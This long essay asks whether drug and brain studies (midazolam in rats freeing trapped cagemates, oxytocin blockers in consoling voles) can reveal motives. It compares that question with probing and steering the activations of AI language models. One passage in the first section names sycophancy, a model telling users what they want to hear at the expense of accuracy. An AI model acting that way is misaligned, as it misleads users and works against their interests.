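# Can mechanisms reveal motives? Drug and brain studies of animal helping, and interpretability in AI models

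## Helping behaviour and the motives that could explain it

Many animals help others of their kind. Ants dig at whatever holds a trapped nestmate, and rats open doors for caged companions. Biologists and psychologists call an act prosocial when it benefits another individual. The word describes the act's effect, not its motive, meaning the goal for which the animal acts. An act can benefit another animal without being done for that purpose. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* benefits larger fish by picking off their parasites, but it is simply feeding. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research*, a review of methods for studying rodent behaviour, uses this fish as its example of a prosocial act with a selfish aim.

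Nobody can observe a motive directly. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have tried to infer the motives of rats and voles using drugs, receptor blockers and brain recordings. Others have begun to read and alter the internal states of AI language models, whose outputs are often helpful and whose motives, if they have any, are just as hard to establish. In both fields, several different motives could produce the same behaviour. A rat opening a door is the most thoroughly disputed example.

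### The trapped cagemate

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason introduced what is now called the helping behaviour test in *Helping a cagemate in need* (2011). They housed rats in pairs, then put one of each pair in a plastic tube (the restrainer) in the middle of an arena and let the other roam. The free rat could open the tube by pushing hard enough to tip its door over. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues, 2016) describes a version with a 50 cm square arena and a 25 cm long tube, which had slits that let the rats smell, hear and touch each other.

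Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway, and either rat could open it the rest of the way. These assisted openings did not count. The experimenter helped because, in pilot work, some rats that failed for the first few days stopped trying.

Of 30 free rats with a trapped cagemate, 23 became consistent openers, and they learned on average by day 6.9. Of 40 control rats, 5 became openers: 2 of 20 with an empty tube, 1 of 8 with a toy rat in the tube, and 2 of 12 with an empty tube and a cagemate loose behind a perforated screen. The last group shows that having a companion out of reach is not enough to make a rat work at opening the door.

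The free rats circled the tube, dug at it and bit it. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants, calls this strikingly similar to what rescuing ants do. The similarity is a good reason not to infer a motive from how an act looks.

Another nine rats faced two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. On days 6 to 12 they opened both tubes equally fast. Six control rats, with chocolate in one tube and nothing in the other, were much slower to open the empty one. The rats with a trapped cagemate ate 3.5 chips on average and the freed cagemate ate the rest, while the controls ate 4.8. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues call this sharing, though the numbers would be the same if the freed rat reached the chips first.

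Not every study has found that rats open the door for a cagemate as readily as for chocolate. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open the door before any cagemate was in the tube. The rats then opened it faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, which agrees with the 2011 result. But *Pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) release their trapped and distressed owners*, which compares rats with dogs, points out that these rats opened it later and less often for a cagemate than for food.

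The 2011 experimenters concluded that rats free a cagemate to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". Wanting to end one's own distress is quite a different motive from wanting to end another's. The experimenters thought empathy was the likely motive, but granted that nobody can prove the inner motivation of an animal that cannot speak.

### Four explanations of one act

Concern is the motive of wanting another's welfare for its own sake. *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, describes it similarly, as helping for the other's benefit rather than one's own. A rat with this motive should open the door for a cagemate in distress and make much less effort for a comfortable one. It should keep opening the door even when doing so brings it no company, and even when it could walk away instead.

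Personal distress is an unpleasant state that another's suffering causes in an observer, and the observer may act to relieve it. It usually arises through emotional contagion, in which an animal exposed to another's emotional state comes to share it. Contagion alone is not a motive, and Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues observe that an animal that merely catches another's alarm may be too overwhelmed to move. They hold that a helper must dampen the feeling in order to help. When opening the door is the only way for the free rat to end its distress, personal distress predicts the same behaviour as concern, including indifference to empty tubes. The predictions differ when the free rat has an exit, because a rat seeking only its own relief should leave if that is easier than opening the door. Experiments on human altruism rely on the same reasoning.

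A third possibility is that the free rat wants company. Rats live in groups, and a trapped cagemate is a potential companion. If this is the motive, the free rat should work about as hard to reach a companion that isn't distressed, and it should lose interest in opening the door once doing so no longer brings the two together.

Finally, the rat may be drawn to the door or to the cues around it. It might enjoy working the mechanism, or it might want to silence an alarm call or get rid of a smell. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues list most of these possibilities in the 2016 paper. A rat that enjoys the mechanism should also open empty tubes, but the 2011 controls mostly did not. The idea has more support in mice, where *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes the rescue to interest in the restraint device itself.

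Alarm calls are harder to rule out as an explanation than the 2011 paper suggests. Microphones picked up calls in about 15% of sampled recordings with a trapped rat, against 3 to 5% with an empty tube or a toy. The paper argues that such infrequent calls could not be what the free rat was acting to stop, but even rare calls can be worth stopping. The rate was also higher, 20 to 27%, on the first three days, when the rats were still learning, and the microphones could not detect any odours the free rat may have been responding to.

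### The dispute over social contact

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues anticipated the social-contact objection and built a second arrangement in which the trapped rat could leave the tube only into a separate arena, so opening the door did not reunite the two rats. They tested nine rats for 29 days with either an empty or an occupied tube, then for 27 days with the other kind. The rats kept opening the door, or started opening it again, when the tube held a cagemate, and eventually stopped when it was empty.

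This result is not decisive, because all nine rats had already spent 12 days in the ordinary set-up, where opening the door let the cagemate out to join them. A trapped cagemate could have become a signal that opening the door would be rewarded, and the habit could have continued after the reward stopped. In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues therefore ran the conditions in a different order, starting with rats that had never had a reunion. *An Empirical Study on the Motivations for Helping Behavior in Rodents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in this experiment, free rats that could not make contact took longer and longer to open the door. Someone who thinks the rats acted out of concern can still ask why the habit in the 2011 rats lasted a month without reward when the same rats gave up on an empty tube. To explain this by habit, the cagemate would have to have kept working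 as a signal for the whole month, which is a long time when no reward ever followed.

In 2015 Sato and colleagues used water instead of the tube. A rat stood soaked on one side of a door, and a cagemate on the dry side could let it through. According to the magazine Discover (2015), helpers repeatedly chose to free the soaked cagemate before taking a treat, and they sometimes shared the treat with it afterwards. The researchers interpreted this as emotional empathy. Putting the cagemate before food suggests that the helper valued the release highly, but a wish for company could explain that as easily as concern could.

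Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues then examined this result in six experiments. In the first, rats in a maze preferred releasing a rat that stood in water to releasing one on dry ground, as Sato's account would predict. In the other five, they traced the preference to two separable rewards, the company of the released rat and, less expectedly, nearness to the pool. If rats like to be near water, comparing a soaked companion with a dry one no longer isolates the effect of the companion's distress.

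Cox and Reichel (2019), in *Rats display empathic behavior independent of the opportunity for social interaction*, take the opposite view. Their rats learned to aid a distressed rat when no social reward followed, and they retained the behaviour over time. This is the best behavioural evidence that the desire for company does not fully explain helping, although the rats put in less effort to help than they did for a social reward. The theory behind the experiment, the Perception Action Model, holds that shared feeling prompts an action that removes the sufferer's distress and, by extension, the observer's. A rat could therefore fit the model perfectly whether it was concerned for the other animal or only relieving its own distress.

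The experiment most relevant to that choice let the free rat escape instead of helping. In *Helping Behavior in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) When an Escape Alternative Is Present*, Carvalheiro, Seara-Cardoso and colleagues (2019) attached a dark compartment to the arena, where the free rat could get away from both its cagemate's distress and the bright open space, which rats dislike. All but one of the adolescent rats still learned to open the restrainer, which a motive of pure escape does not predict. However, they took significantly longer than rats with no way out. They may have been helping partly for relief, which they could now get with less effort in the dark compartment, or they may just have liked being in the dark. How much the trapped rat struggled made no difference to door-opening, while exploratory behaviour in both animals was associated with faster opening. Neither concern nor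 personal distress explains these last results very well.

Han and colleagues later varied both contact and escape in 108 rats. They first used chocolate to train the free rats to open the tube by touching a wall sensor five separate times, so the rats already knew how to open it when the tests began. Then they replaced the chocolate with a familiar rat, an unfamiliar rat, a toy or nothing. With no dark room available, rats that could join the trapped rat afterwards kept opening the tube quickly. Rats that could not join it slowed from session to session and finally stopped opening the tube within the 15 minutes allowed. Adding a dark room slowed the rats that could have contact but kept the others opening. In a third experiment, earlier experience of contact helped to sustain opening in rats that could no longer have it, as the critics had suspected of the nine rats in 2011.

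Han and colleagues conclude that the main motives are the wish for contact and the pursuit of an interesting environment, and that relief of distress plays a smaller part. They are right to include the environment, because the rats with access to the companion also gained another chamber to explore, and the design does not cleanly separate the two gains. Their claim about relief is less convincing. If the free rats opened the door to end their own discomfort, having an exit should have made them open it less, but among the rats without contact it made them open it more.

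The wish for company remains a real and probably strong motive, but Cox and Reichel's result makes it hard to treat as the only one. Simple interest in the tube explains little about how rats first come to open it, because few control rats did so. Concern and personal distress both remain possible, and behavioural studies have hardly begun to separate them. The test with the dark compartment is the one serious attempt. *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a 2026 review, still raises the question of whether a rat that frees its cagemate shows empathy or a selfish desire for contact.

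### Is door-opening aimed at anything?

All of this assumes that the free rat opens the door to achieve something. The 2011 paper argues that the behaviour is goal-directed, citing changes in how the rats opened the door. Early on, they opened it in several ways and froze when it fell with a noise. By days 6 to 12, they consistently lifted it with their heads and no longer froze.

Researchers who study animal learning use the term "goal-directed" more strictly, for an action that an animal performs because of the outcome it expects. Such an action changes when the outcome loses its value or when the action no longer produces it, and researchers have a test for each case.

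In outcome devaluation, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for sugar, then, away from the lever, pairs the sugar with illness so that the rat comes to dislike it. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever but gives it no sugar, so it cannot learn anything new from pressing. The rat now presses less if it had been pressing to get the sugar, but keeps pressing as before if it had been doing so from habit.

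The other test changes the contingency, which is the difference the action makes to the chance of the outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The experimenter delivers sugar as often when the rat does not press as when it does. This brings ΔP to zero even though the rat still gets sugar, and goal-directed pressing declines.

By this standard, smooth technique and a lack of surprise prove little, since a well-practised habit has both. The rat experiments come closest to the contingency test. In 2011, rats kept opening the door when the trapped rat was released into a separate arena, so either reunion was not their goal or they had stopped acting for a goal. In the experiment by Silberberg's group, experienced rats kept touching the door when this no longer freed another rat. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, free rats that had been through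 a series of trials with a trapped rat kept opening the box when it was empty. These last two results look like habit. The 2011 rats that stopped opening the empty tube are evidence against habit, but some of what experimenters count as helping in the second week of testing may be routine.

A proper devaluation test is easy to imagine if the motive is company. The experimenter could let the free rat spend an hour with other rats beforehand and see whether it still opens the door. A test for concern is much harder to imagine, because the experimenter would have to make the cagemate's release worth less to the free rat without changing what the free rat sees, hears and smells. Passing both tests would only show that the rat has some goal, since a rat that opens the door to relieve its own distress would pass them too.

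### From behaviour to mechanism

The free rat's motive is hard to identify because opening the door has several effects at once. It frees the trapped rat, ends any distress the free rat had caught from it, and usually provides company. A partition between the rats can remove the company, but it can't remove the free rat's relief while leaving the trapped rat's, because the free rat feels relief when the trapped rat does.

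Researchers therefore turned to mechanistic evidence, which comes from measuring or altering the internal processes that produce behaviour. If a free rat goes to the door because it has caught the trapped rat's distress, then reducing the free rat's anxiety should keep it away. To test this, researchers in the 2016 experiment gave free rats the anti-anxiety drug midazolam. Other groups blocked receptors for social hormones or recorded from brain regions that respond to another's pain. To infer motives from such evidence, researchers must already know which internal process belongs to which motive, and they cannot learn this from a change in behaviour after a drug.

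Language models present a similar problem. Developers train a neural network to predict text, then train it further to answer users as a helpful character, the Assistant. As the network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple measure of a concept in these activations, often just a direction in the space of their possible values. One common way to find this direction is to average the activations over texts that involve a concept, such as despair, and subtract the average over texts that do not. The result is a vector *v*, and for any new activation *h* the product *v* · *h* gives a score for the concept. In steering, researchers use the same vector to replace *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, then look for changes in the output. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the concept.

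Suppose a user describes a miserable week and the model gives kind, sensible advice. Concern for the user would explain that answer. So would a disposition to seek approval, which training can instil by rewarding answers people like. Elsewhere, the same disposition appears as sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Or the network may be playing a role, producing the Assistant's lines as it could produce a villain's, without a goal of its own. All three would lead to much the same answer to an ordinary request. Could researchers use probes and steering to find out which one produced it?

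## An anti-anxiety drug given to rats that could free a cagemate

Midazolam is a benzodiazepine, like Valium. It strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, at the GABA-A receptor. Neurons all over the brain carry this receptor, so besides calming an animal, midazolam reduces exploration, causes drowsiness and, at high doses, brings on sleep.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues used the drug to test whether a rat must share its cagemate's distress before it will open the door. This is a narrower question than why the rat opens it. In their 2016 paper, they call it debatable whether a free rat intends to benefit the trapped one. They set out to show that helping requires an emotional response to the other's distress, which they would count as a rodent form of empathy.

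### Five groups over twelve days

The main experiment used 80 pairs of male rats, in five groups of 16 pairs, on the usual 12-day schedule. The free rats in one group got no injection. Those in the other four groups got an injection before every session: saline (salt water), midazolam at 1.25 mg per kilogram of body weight, midazolam at 2.0 mg/kg, or nadolol at 10 mg/kg. The free rat had 40 minutes to open the door.

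The experiment included a saline group because injections themselves are stressful, even for rats that have had several days to get used to them. Nadolol, a beta-blocker, stops adrenaline and related chemicals from speeding up the heart but does not enter the brain. Midazolam calms both the body and the brain, so if rats went to the door because their hearts were pounding, nadolol should have kept them away too.

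The table gives the mean number of openings per rat over the 12 days. It includes a second experiment, with eight rats per group, in which the tube held chocolate.

| Treatment of the free rat | Cagemate in the tube | Chocolate in the tube |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 5.7 | not tested |
| Saline | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Nadolol | 4.3 | not tested |
| Midazolam, 1.25 mg/kg | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Midazolam, 2.0 mg/kg | 1.0 | 5.0 |

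Rats on the high dose released their cagemates about a quarter as often as rats on saline. Nadolol made no difference, so the anti-anxiety drug probably worked inside the brain rather than by slowing the heart.

Rats on the low dose of midazolam (1.25 mg/kg) opened the door 3.9 times on average, about the same as the 4.0 times for rats on saline. The claim that midazolam abolishes helping is therefore true only of the high dose, and only loosely, since the 16 rats on that dose still opened the door about once each on average, for a total of about 16 releases.

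The low dose may have affected the timing. Most rats open the door faster as the days go by, but those on the low dose were fairly quick at first and slow by the end. Their slight overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that rats on either dose showed no evidence of learning. However, the low-dose trend did not differ significantly from the saline trend (p = 0.18), so the evidence that the low dose had an effect is weak. The high-dose trend did differ from saline (p = 0.02). Over the last three days, high-dose rats were also significantly slower than uninjected rats and rats on nadolol, but the experimenters report no such difference from rats on saline, the proper comparison for an injected drug.

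Summaries of the finding tend to leave out the dose. *Helping behavior in rats*, a book chapter on the test, reports that a benzodiazepine blocks door-opening. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a 2020 review, gives a more careful description, stating that treated rats release their partners less often, "potentially" because they feel less sympathy.

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same laboratory. In *The bystander effect in rats*, Havlik, Vieira Sugano and colleagues (2020) tested whether an idle companion discourages a rat from freeing a trapped one, and they used midazolam to keep the companions from helping. They started with 2 mg/kg, the high dose in the 2016 study, but doubled it after drugged rats opened the door in two of the first eight sessions. At 4 mg/kg, drugged rats opened it in 8 of 376 sessions, although they kept a normal posture and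 moved freely around the arena.

This confirms that rats given a high dose of midazolam seldom free a trapped rat. It is weaker evidence about why, because Havlik and colleagues had no reason to run the comparisons that would explain it. They did not test the 4 mg/kg dose with chocolate, the drugged rats were strangers to the trapped rat, and an undrugged rat in the same arena could reach the door first.

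### Chocolate as the control

A drug can keep a rat from opening a door simply by making it sleepy, clumsy or slow to learn. To rule this out, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put five chocolate chips in the tube and let the free rat into the arena alone. This chocolate test was their specificity control, a comparison meant to show that an intervention changes the behaviour of interest and leaves comparable behaviour intact.

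Rats on the high dose opened the tube 5.0 times for chocolate, compared with 1.0 for a cagemate, and they got faster with practice. The drug had not left them unable to open the door or learn how, so a purely physical explanation of the drop in helping is very hard to maintain.

As a specificity control, however, the test went wrong. If midazolam had left chocolate-seeking intact, drugged rats and saline rats would have opened the tube about equally often. But the saline rats opened it only 2.0 times in 12 days and showed no sign of learning, while the drugged rats opened it more than twice as often.

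Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be right. Benzodiazepines can make food more palatable, and the injection may have left the saline rats too anxious to go and get the chocolate. To reach the tube, the rats had to cross open ground, which rats dislike, and those tested with chocolate had no other rat nearby. Rats are bolder when another rat is present, an effect known as social buffering, so the rats tested with a trapped cagemate had an advantage.

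If midazolam made chocolate tastier, rats could have overcome mild sedation to get chocolate but not to free a cagemate, which would make the chocolate test a weaker control for sedation than it looks. If midazolam made the rats less nervous, the high-dose result is more impressive, because those rats should also have been bolder about approaching their cagemate's tube, yet they opened it less.

But the low dose is hard to explain if anxiety drives helping. It produced more openings for chocolate than any other treatment, so it presumably calmed the rats, yet they released their cagemates as often as rats on saline did. Perhaps the drug had two effects that cancelled out, making rats readier to approach the tube but less inclined to open it again after the first time. That would fit their quick start and slow finish. This is a guess, because the experimenters report no separate measure of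 how anxious the rats were under either dose.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues also suggest, based on the saline rats, that helping a trapped rat has greater motivational value than chocolate. They call the difference significant at p = 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and they compare rats that had company with rats that were alone and had just had an injection. The uninjected rats in the 2011 study showed no such preference.

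### Could the drug have spoiled the company?

The 2016 paper appeared during a dispute over whether rats open the tube simply because they want a companion. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues used the drug result to argue against that explanation. Drugged rats readily opened the tube for chocolate, so if a trapped cagemate were just another attraction, they should have opened it for the cagemate too.

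This argument assumes that midazolam does not weaken a rat's desire for company. The chocolate test cannot show that, because chocolate is not a social reward. A drug could reduce the pleasure of being with another rat while leaving the pleasure of eating unchanged, or even increasing it.

The pattern of openings gives some reason to suspect this. The experimenters estimated each rat's chance of opening the door on each day, then simulated the 12 days 10,000 times, assuming that one day's opening had no influence on the next. In these simulations, uninjected rats typically followed 85% of openings with another the next day. The actual figure for these rats was 96% (78 of 81), which suggests that releasing the cagemate was rewarding. For rats on the high dose, the actual figure was 29% (4 of 14), no higher than expected by chance.

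Haozhe Shan, who built the model, interprets the results in a University of Chicago press release, *Study finds anti-anxiety drug limits rats' empathetic behavior*. He says the drugged rats didn't find the outcome rewarding, presumably because the situation had not troubled them to begin with. That is possible, but a rat that no longer enjoyed its cagemate's company would produce the same results.

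There is some indirect evidence that drugs acting on GABA-A receptors can make other rats less appealing. In *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior*, researchers infused muscimol, which activates these receptors, into the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry. Young rats then played less, but they sniffed and groomed each other just as much and explored the cage more. So inhibition in one small region can reduce play without making rats sluggish or generally unsociable. *Consequences of early postnatal benzodiazepines exposure in rats. II. Social behavior* (Mikulecká, Šubrt and colleagues, 2014) found that rats given the benzodiazepine clonazepam in their second week of life later played less, though a drug can alter a developing brain in ways that a single dose in an adult does not. However, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues cite earlier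 studies in which benzodiazepines made rats more willing to approach and less aggressive.

Midazolam could also affect social behaviour through the hormone oxytocin, without affecting distress. Benzodiazepines can reduce oxytocin release, and in *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, voles that lacked the oxytocin receptor were worse at learning to free a soaked partner. The evidence in rats is less clear. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior*, Hazani, Breton and colleagues (2025) suppressed oxytocin neurons in six rats and compared them with six untreated ones. The treated rats spent less time socialising. Two of them became regular door-openers, compared with four of the untreated rats. With so few animals, the difference could easily be chance.

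The same study compared helpers with non-helpers among rats given no drug. Of 32 free rats, 14 became regular openers. Before the test, these rats and their cagemates had spent more time interacting than the other pairs had. How timid a rat was in an open arena did not predict whether it would help. This does not contradict the midazolam result, because ordinary timidity is different from distress at a cagemate's confinement. But the difference in interaction time means that the explanation has to include fondness for the companion, and a fond rat might want either its companion's welfare or its companion's company.

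MDMA (ecstasy) often makes rats more sociable. In *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, “Ecstasy”) disrupts helping behaviour*, Sáez-Briones, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave it to rats that could let another rat out of a shallow pool, expecting it to increase helping. At 5 and 10 mg/kg, the rats stopped opening the door altogether. At lower doses, inexperienced helpers did no worse than on saline.

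If rats opened the door mainly for company, and MDMA made company more attractive, the drug should have increased door-opening, but it stopped the helping. Sáez-Briones and colleagues suggest that MDMA may have reduced anxiety, as midazolam does, though they did not test this. They had earlier found that 10 mg/kg calmed rats but 5 mg/kg did not. Both doses stopped the helping, which counts against their explanation. They also ran no equivalent of the chocolate test, so the drug may have disrupted door-opening of any kind. At least one recent study found that 5 mg/kg of MDMA made young male rats less interested in other rats. If that happened here too, less helping is what we would expect from rats that open the door for company.

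A simple, direct test of the company explanation would be to put a calm, comfortable rat behind a door and see whether midazolam makes the free rat less willing to open it. If it does, the 2016 argument fails. If drugged rats open the door to calm companions but ignore distressed ones, the argument is much stronger. Researchers have mostly studied rodent helping under unpleasant conditions instead. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a 2024 review, includes 37 studies that used helping tasks, all of which involved restraint, water, electric shock or something similarly unpleasant.

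### Why concern and relief predict the same result

Suppose that the drug did work by reducing the free rat's response to its cagemate's distress. What would that reveal about the rat's motive?

If the rat opens the door to relieve its own bad feeling, a rat given midazolam should leave the door closed, because the drug has already ended that feeling.

If the rat acts from concern, it must first notice that something is wrong, and in a rat this may well depend on catching some of its cagemate's distress. A rat that midazolam has made indifferent to that distress would not want to end it, so it would leave the door shut in this case too.

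Some invented numbers show what this does to the odds. Imagine someone who starts out giving equal probability to four explanations: concern, relief of personal distress, a wish for company, and an interest in the door that involves no emotional response to the cagemate. She then estimates how likely each explanation made the result, which is that a high dose cuts door-opening for a cagemate and not for chocolate. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each explanation:

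P(explanation | result) = P(result | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(result)

With the invented figures below, P(result) is 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5.

| Explanation (all figures invented) | Probability before | Chance of the result if true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | 25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Relief of personal distress | 25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| Wish for company | 25% | 0.3 | 15% |
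| Interest in the door | 25% | 0.1 | 5% |

After the experiment, the probability she gives to interest in the door as the explanation has fallen from 25% to 5%, and the combined probability of the two explanations that begin with the cagemate's distress has risen from 50% to 80%. She still considers those two equally likely, as she did before the experiment.

The 0.3 for company depends on whether midazolam dulls social reward, the question in the previous section. If she decides that it probably does, she might raise the figure to 0.8. Concern, relief and company then come out at 32% each, with 4% left for interest in the door. The drug result would still be evidence against the idea that the rat has no social feelings, but it would no longer help distinguish between concern, relief and company.

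She might also think 0.8 is too high for concern. People can want to help without being anxious, as a calm nurse does, and a rat with that kind of concern would go on helping under midazolam. If she lowers the figure for concern to 0.6 and leaves relief at 0.8, the odds of concern to relief become 3 to 4. The drug result would then count slightly against the claim that rats are altruists.

In the press release, Peggy Mason, the senior researcher, says, "The rats help each other because they care," and says of the nadolol result, "They just have to care inside their brain." The experiment supports her reasonably well if caring means having an emotional reaction to another's distress, but it doesn't show whether a rat wants the other rat to be better off. The nadolol result helps to locate the anti-anxiety drug's effect in the brain, but a rat's wish for its own relief would also be there.

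### The stress-hormone measurements

The 2016 paper also includes an experiment without drugs that seems at first to separate the two motives. The experimenters trapped one rat from each of 20 new pairs in a tube, taped the tube shut and left the free rat with its trapped cagemate for 40 minutes. Before and after, they measured blood levels of corticosterone, a hormone that rats release under stress. They then ran the ordinary helping test over the following 12 days.

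The free rats whose corticosterone had risen most were the slowest to open the door. The relationship was strong for a behavioural experiment: differences in the hormone response accounted for about half of the variation in opening times (r² = 0.52). The trapped rats' hormone levels did not predict how quickly the door was opened.

The most distressed rats opened the door least, though they should have had the most to gain if rats open it to relieve their own distress. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues note a parallel in people, in whom personal distress works against concern for others. But a badly frightened rat may stay near the walls or fail to learn, whatever it wants, so slow opening does not show whether the rat lacked the motive or was too frightened to act on it.

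The rise in the hormone may not have reflected distress about the cagemate, either. No comparison group spent the 40 minutes with an empty tube, so some of the rise could have come from the arena, the handling or the blood-taking. A rat that pushed hard at the taped door and failed might also have ended the session more stressed and less inclined to try again. In the ordinary test, assisted openings guard against this.

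The hormone result also seems to conflict with the drug result. Midazolam reduced both anxiety and helping, but the rats with the smallest stress response helped most. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reconcile the two with an inverted U, in which helping is greatest at moderate arousal and declines when arousal is lower or higher. In their account, the drugged rats had too little arousal to be motivated to open the door, and the rats with the most corticosterone had too much arousal to help as often.

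The inverted U seems to have been fitted to the results afterwards rather than predicted, since it appears in the paper's discussion and the introduction gives a different reason for measuring the hormone. Midazolam might have stopped rats from helping by damping the stress-hormone system. If so, rats with weak hormone responses should have been poor helpers, but they were the best ones.

The idea had precedents. Stress has an inverted-U effect on learning and memory, and another group had recently reported that moderate stress made rats share water more while extreme stress made them share it less. But neither experiment in the paper shows the curve. The hormone data run in one direction, with the weakest responders opening the door soonest. This does not fit the paper's conclusion that a moderate level of arousal best predicted helping. The evidence for the low-arousal side of the curve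 comes entirely from the midazolam rats, whose hormone levels nobody measured, and the experimenters warn that calming a rat with midazolam is not the same as giving it a low hormone response. Because the two results come from different animals and were measured on different scales, they are compatible with an inverted U but also with many other curves.

Later work on mice supports one half of the account, that stress hormones hold back emotional contagion. Mice in pain writhe, and familiar mice tend to writhe more when they can see each other in pain. Strangers normally do not. In *Prelimbic cortex glucocorticoid receptors regulate the stress-mediated inhibition of pain contagion*, researchers gave pairs of strangers metyrapone, a drug that blocks the production of stress hormones. The mice then writhed more, and more in time with each other. This is better evidence than hormone measurements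 alone because the experimenters altered the hormone.

But the mouse study concerns contagion, and the mice had no way to help each other. The corresponding experiment on helping would give metyrapone to rats that could free a trapped cagemate. If the hormone itself held back the poorest helpers in 2016, similar rats given metyrapone should open the door sooner. A drug that lowers the stress response would then increase helping, whereas midazolam reduced it.

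## Blocking and deleting oxytocin receptors in voles

Midazolam acts on neurons all over the brain, so the rat experiment could not show which of them mattered for helping. Researchers at Emory University blocked the receptor for the hormone oxytocin in one small brain region of prairie voles (*Microtus ochrogaster*), then measured whether the voles still comforted a distressed companion.

Prairie voles are unusually sociable rodents. Mates form lasting bonds, share a nest and raise their young together. The Emory group studied consolation, which is friendly contact from a bystander that calms a distressed individual. Researchers had reported it in great apes, elephants, and the dog and crow families, mostly by watching animals after natural fights.

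### The consolation test

In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents* (2016), Burkett, Andari and colleagues housed voles in pairs, then separated each pair for about 24 minutes. During that time, one vole either sat alone or received five light foot shocks, each paired with a tone. The other vole, the observer, did not see this. The experimenters then reunited them and timed how long the observer licked and groomed its companion.

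In 12 pairs, observers started grooming sooner and groomed for longer if their companion had received shocks. Separation alone did not increase grooming. Across 13 pooled experiments, the response usually began within a minute and lasted at least ten minutes.

The reunion also calmed the shocked voles. Voles left alone for five minutes after the shocks tended to avoid the exposed arms of a raised maze, a standard sign of anxiety in rodents. Voles that spent those five minutes with the observer explored the exposed arms as much as unshocked voles did. Each group had 10 or 11 animals. This compares company with solitude, so it doesn't show that the grooming itself calmed them.

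The experimenters compared 37 mated pairs, 22 pairs of same-sex siblings and 20 pairs of strangers. Before the shocks, observers groomed strangers as much as voles they knew. After the shocks, they gave extra grooming to mates and siblings, and to unrelated cagemates in a smaller test, but not to strangers. Burkett and colleagues take this as evidence that observers were not just reacting to unpleasant cues, since a shocked stranger should give off the same ones. That is reasonable, although a vole may also find it easier to notice a change in an animal whose normal smell and behaviour it knows.

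Meadow voles, a closely related species, did not groom a shocked companion any more than usual. Burkett's dissertation, *The Neurobiology of Consolation in the Prairie Vole* (2016), reports that the test used 12 males, each with a female he had lived with for three days. The males may lack the consoling response altogether, or they may not have been attached to these females, since meadow voles don't form pair bonds. Siblings raised together would have made a better comparison.

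The dissertation also reports that, for at least three days after meeting a shocked companion, observers tended to groom more after ordinary separations too. Burkett suggests that observers stopped distinguishing between the two situations, or that the shocked voles had become distressed by separation itself. He concluded that experimenters could not reliably repeat the test on the same pair. Drug studies therefore had to compare different animals, which makes small groups more of a problem.

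The 2016 paper claims that voles need the oxytocin receptor to console, that the observer shares its companion's emotional state, and that consoling is based on empathy. Different data support each claim.

### Do voles need the receptor to console?

The experimenters gave observers an oxytocin antagonist, which blocks the receptor. They first injected it into the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, from which it can spread widely. They then injected it into either the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region that is active in people who see others in pain, or the neighbouring prelimbic cortex. Control voles received the same injection without the antagonist.

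| Site of injection | Voles given antagonist | Control voles | Extra grooming of a shocked companion under the antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricles | 16 | 12 | Absent |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 8 | 7 | Absent |
| Prelimbic cortex | 8 | 9 | Present |

The researchers chose the cingulate because of an earlier measurement of FOS, a protein made by neurons that have recently been active. Observers had more FOS in the cingulate after meeting a shocked companion than after meeting an unshocked one. The difference remained when a barrier kept the two voles apart, so grooming could not have caused it.

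Delivering the antagonist to the ventricles did not change how much observers groomed their companions before the separation. This is a better specificity control than the chocolate test in the midazolam study. Getting chocolate and freeing a cagemate differ in many ways, but the vole makes the same movements towards the same animal before and after the separation, and only the companion's distress is different. If the drug had made voles sleepy, clumsy or generally unsociable, they should have groomed less before the separation too.

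The prelimbic injections make it unlikely that the antagonist worked by leaking into nearby tissue. But with only seven to nine voles per group, the experiment could have missed a modest prelimbic effect. The paper also reports a separate test for each region, and a significant effect in one but not the other is weaker evidence that the regions differ than a direct comparison would be.

### Does the observer share its companion's state?

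The evidence for this comes from undrugged voles. In 24 pairs, both the shocked vole and the observer groomed themselves more after the reunion, which is a sign of anxiety. In another 12 pairs, the experimenters played the tone that had accompanied the shocks. The shocked vole froze, and the observer, which had never learned to fear the tone, tended to freeze at the same moments.

They also measured the stress hormone corticosterone in pairs reunited across a clear, perforated barrier. Observers' levels rose if their companion had received shocks, and the two animals' levels were closely related (r² = 0.82, in nine pairs). After an ordinary separation, their levels were not related (r² below 0.01, in 11 pairs).

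These results are good evidence of emotional contagion. The freezing is the most ambiguous result, because a vole that sees another freeze has reason to suspect danger and may be afraid for itself. The hormone result is harder to explain as a response to danger in general, because the most stressed voles had the most stressed observers.

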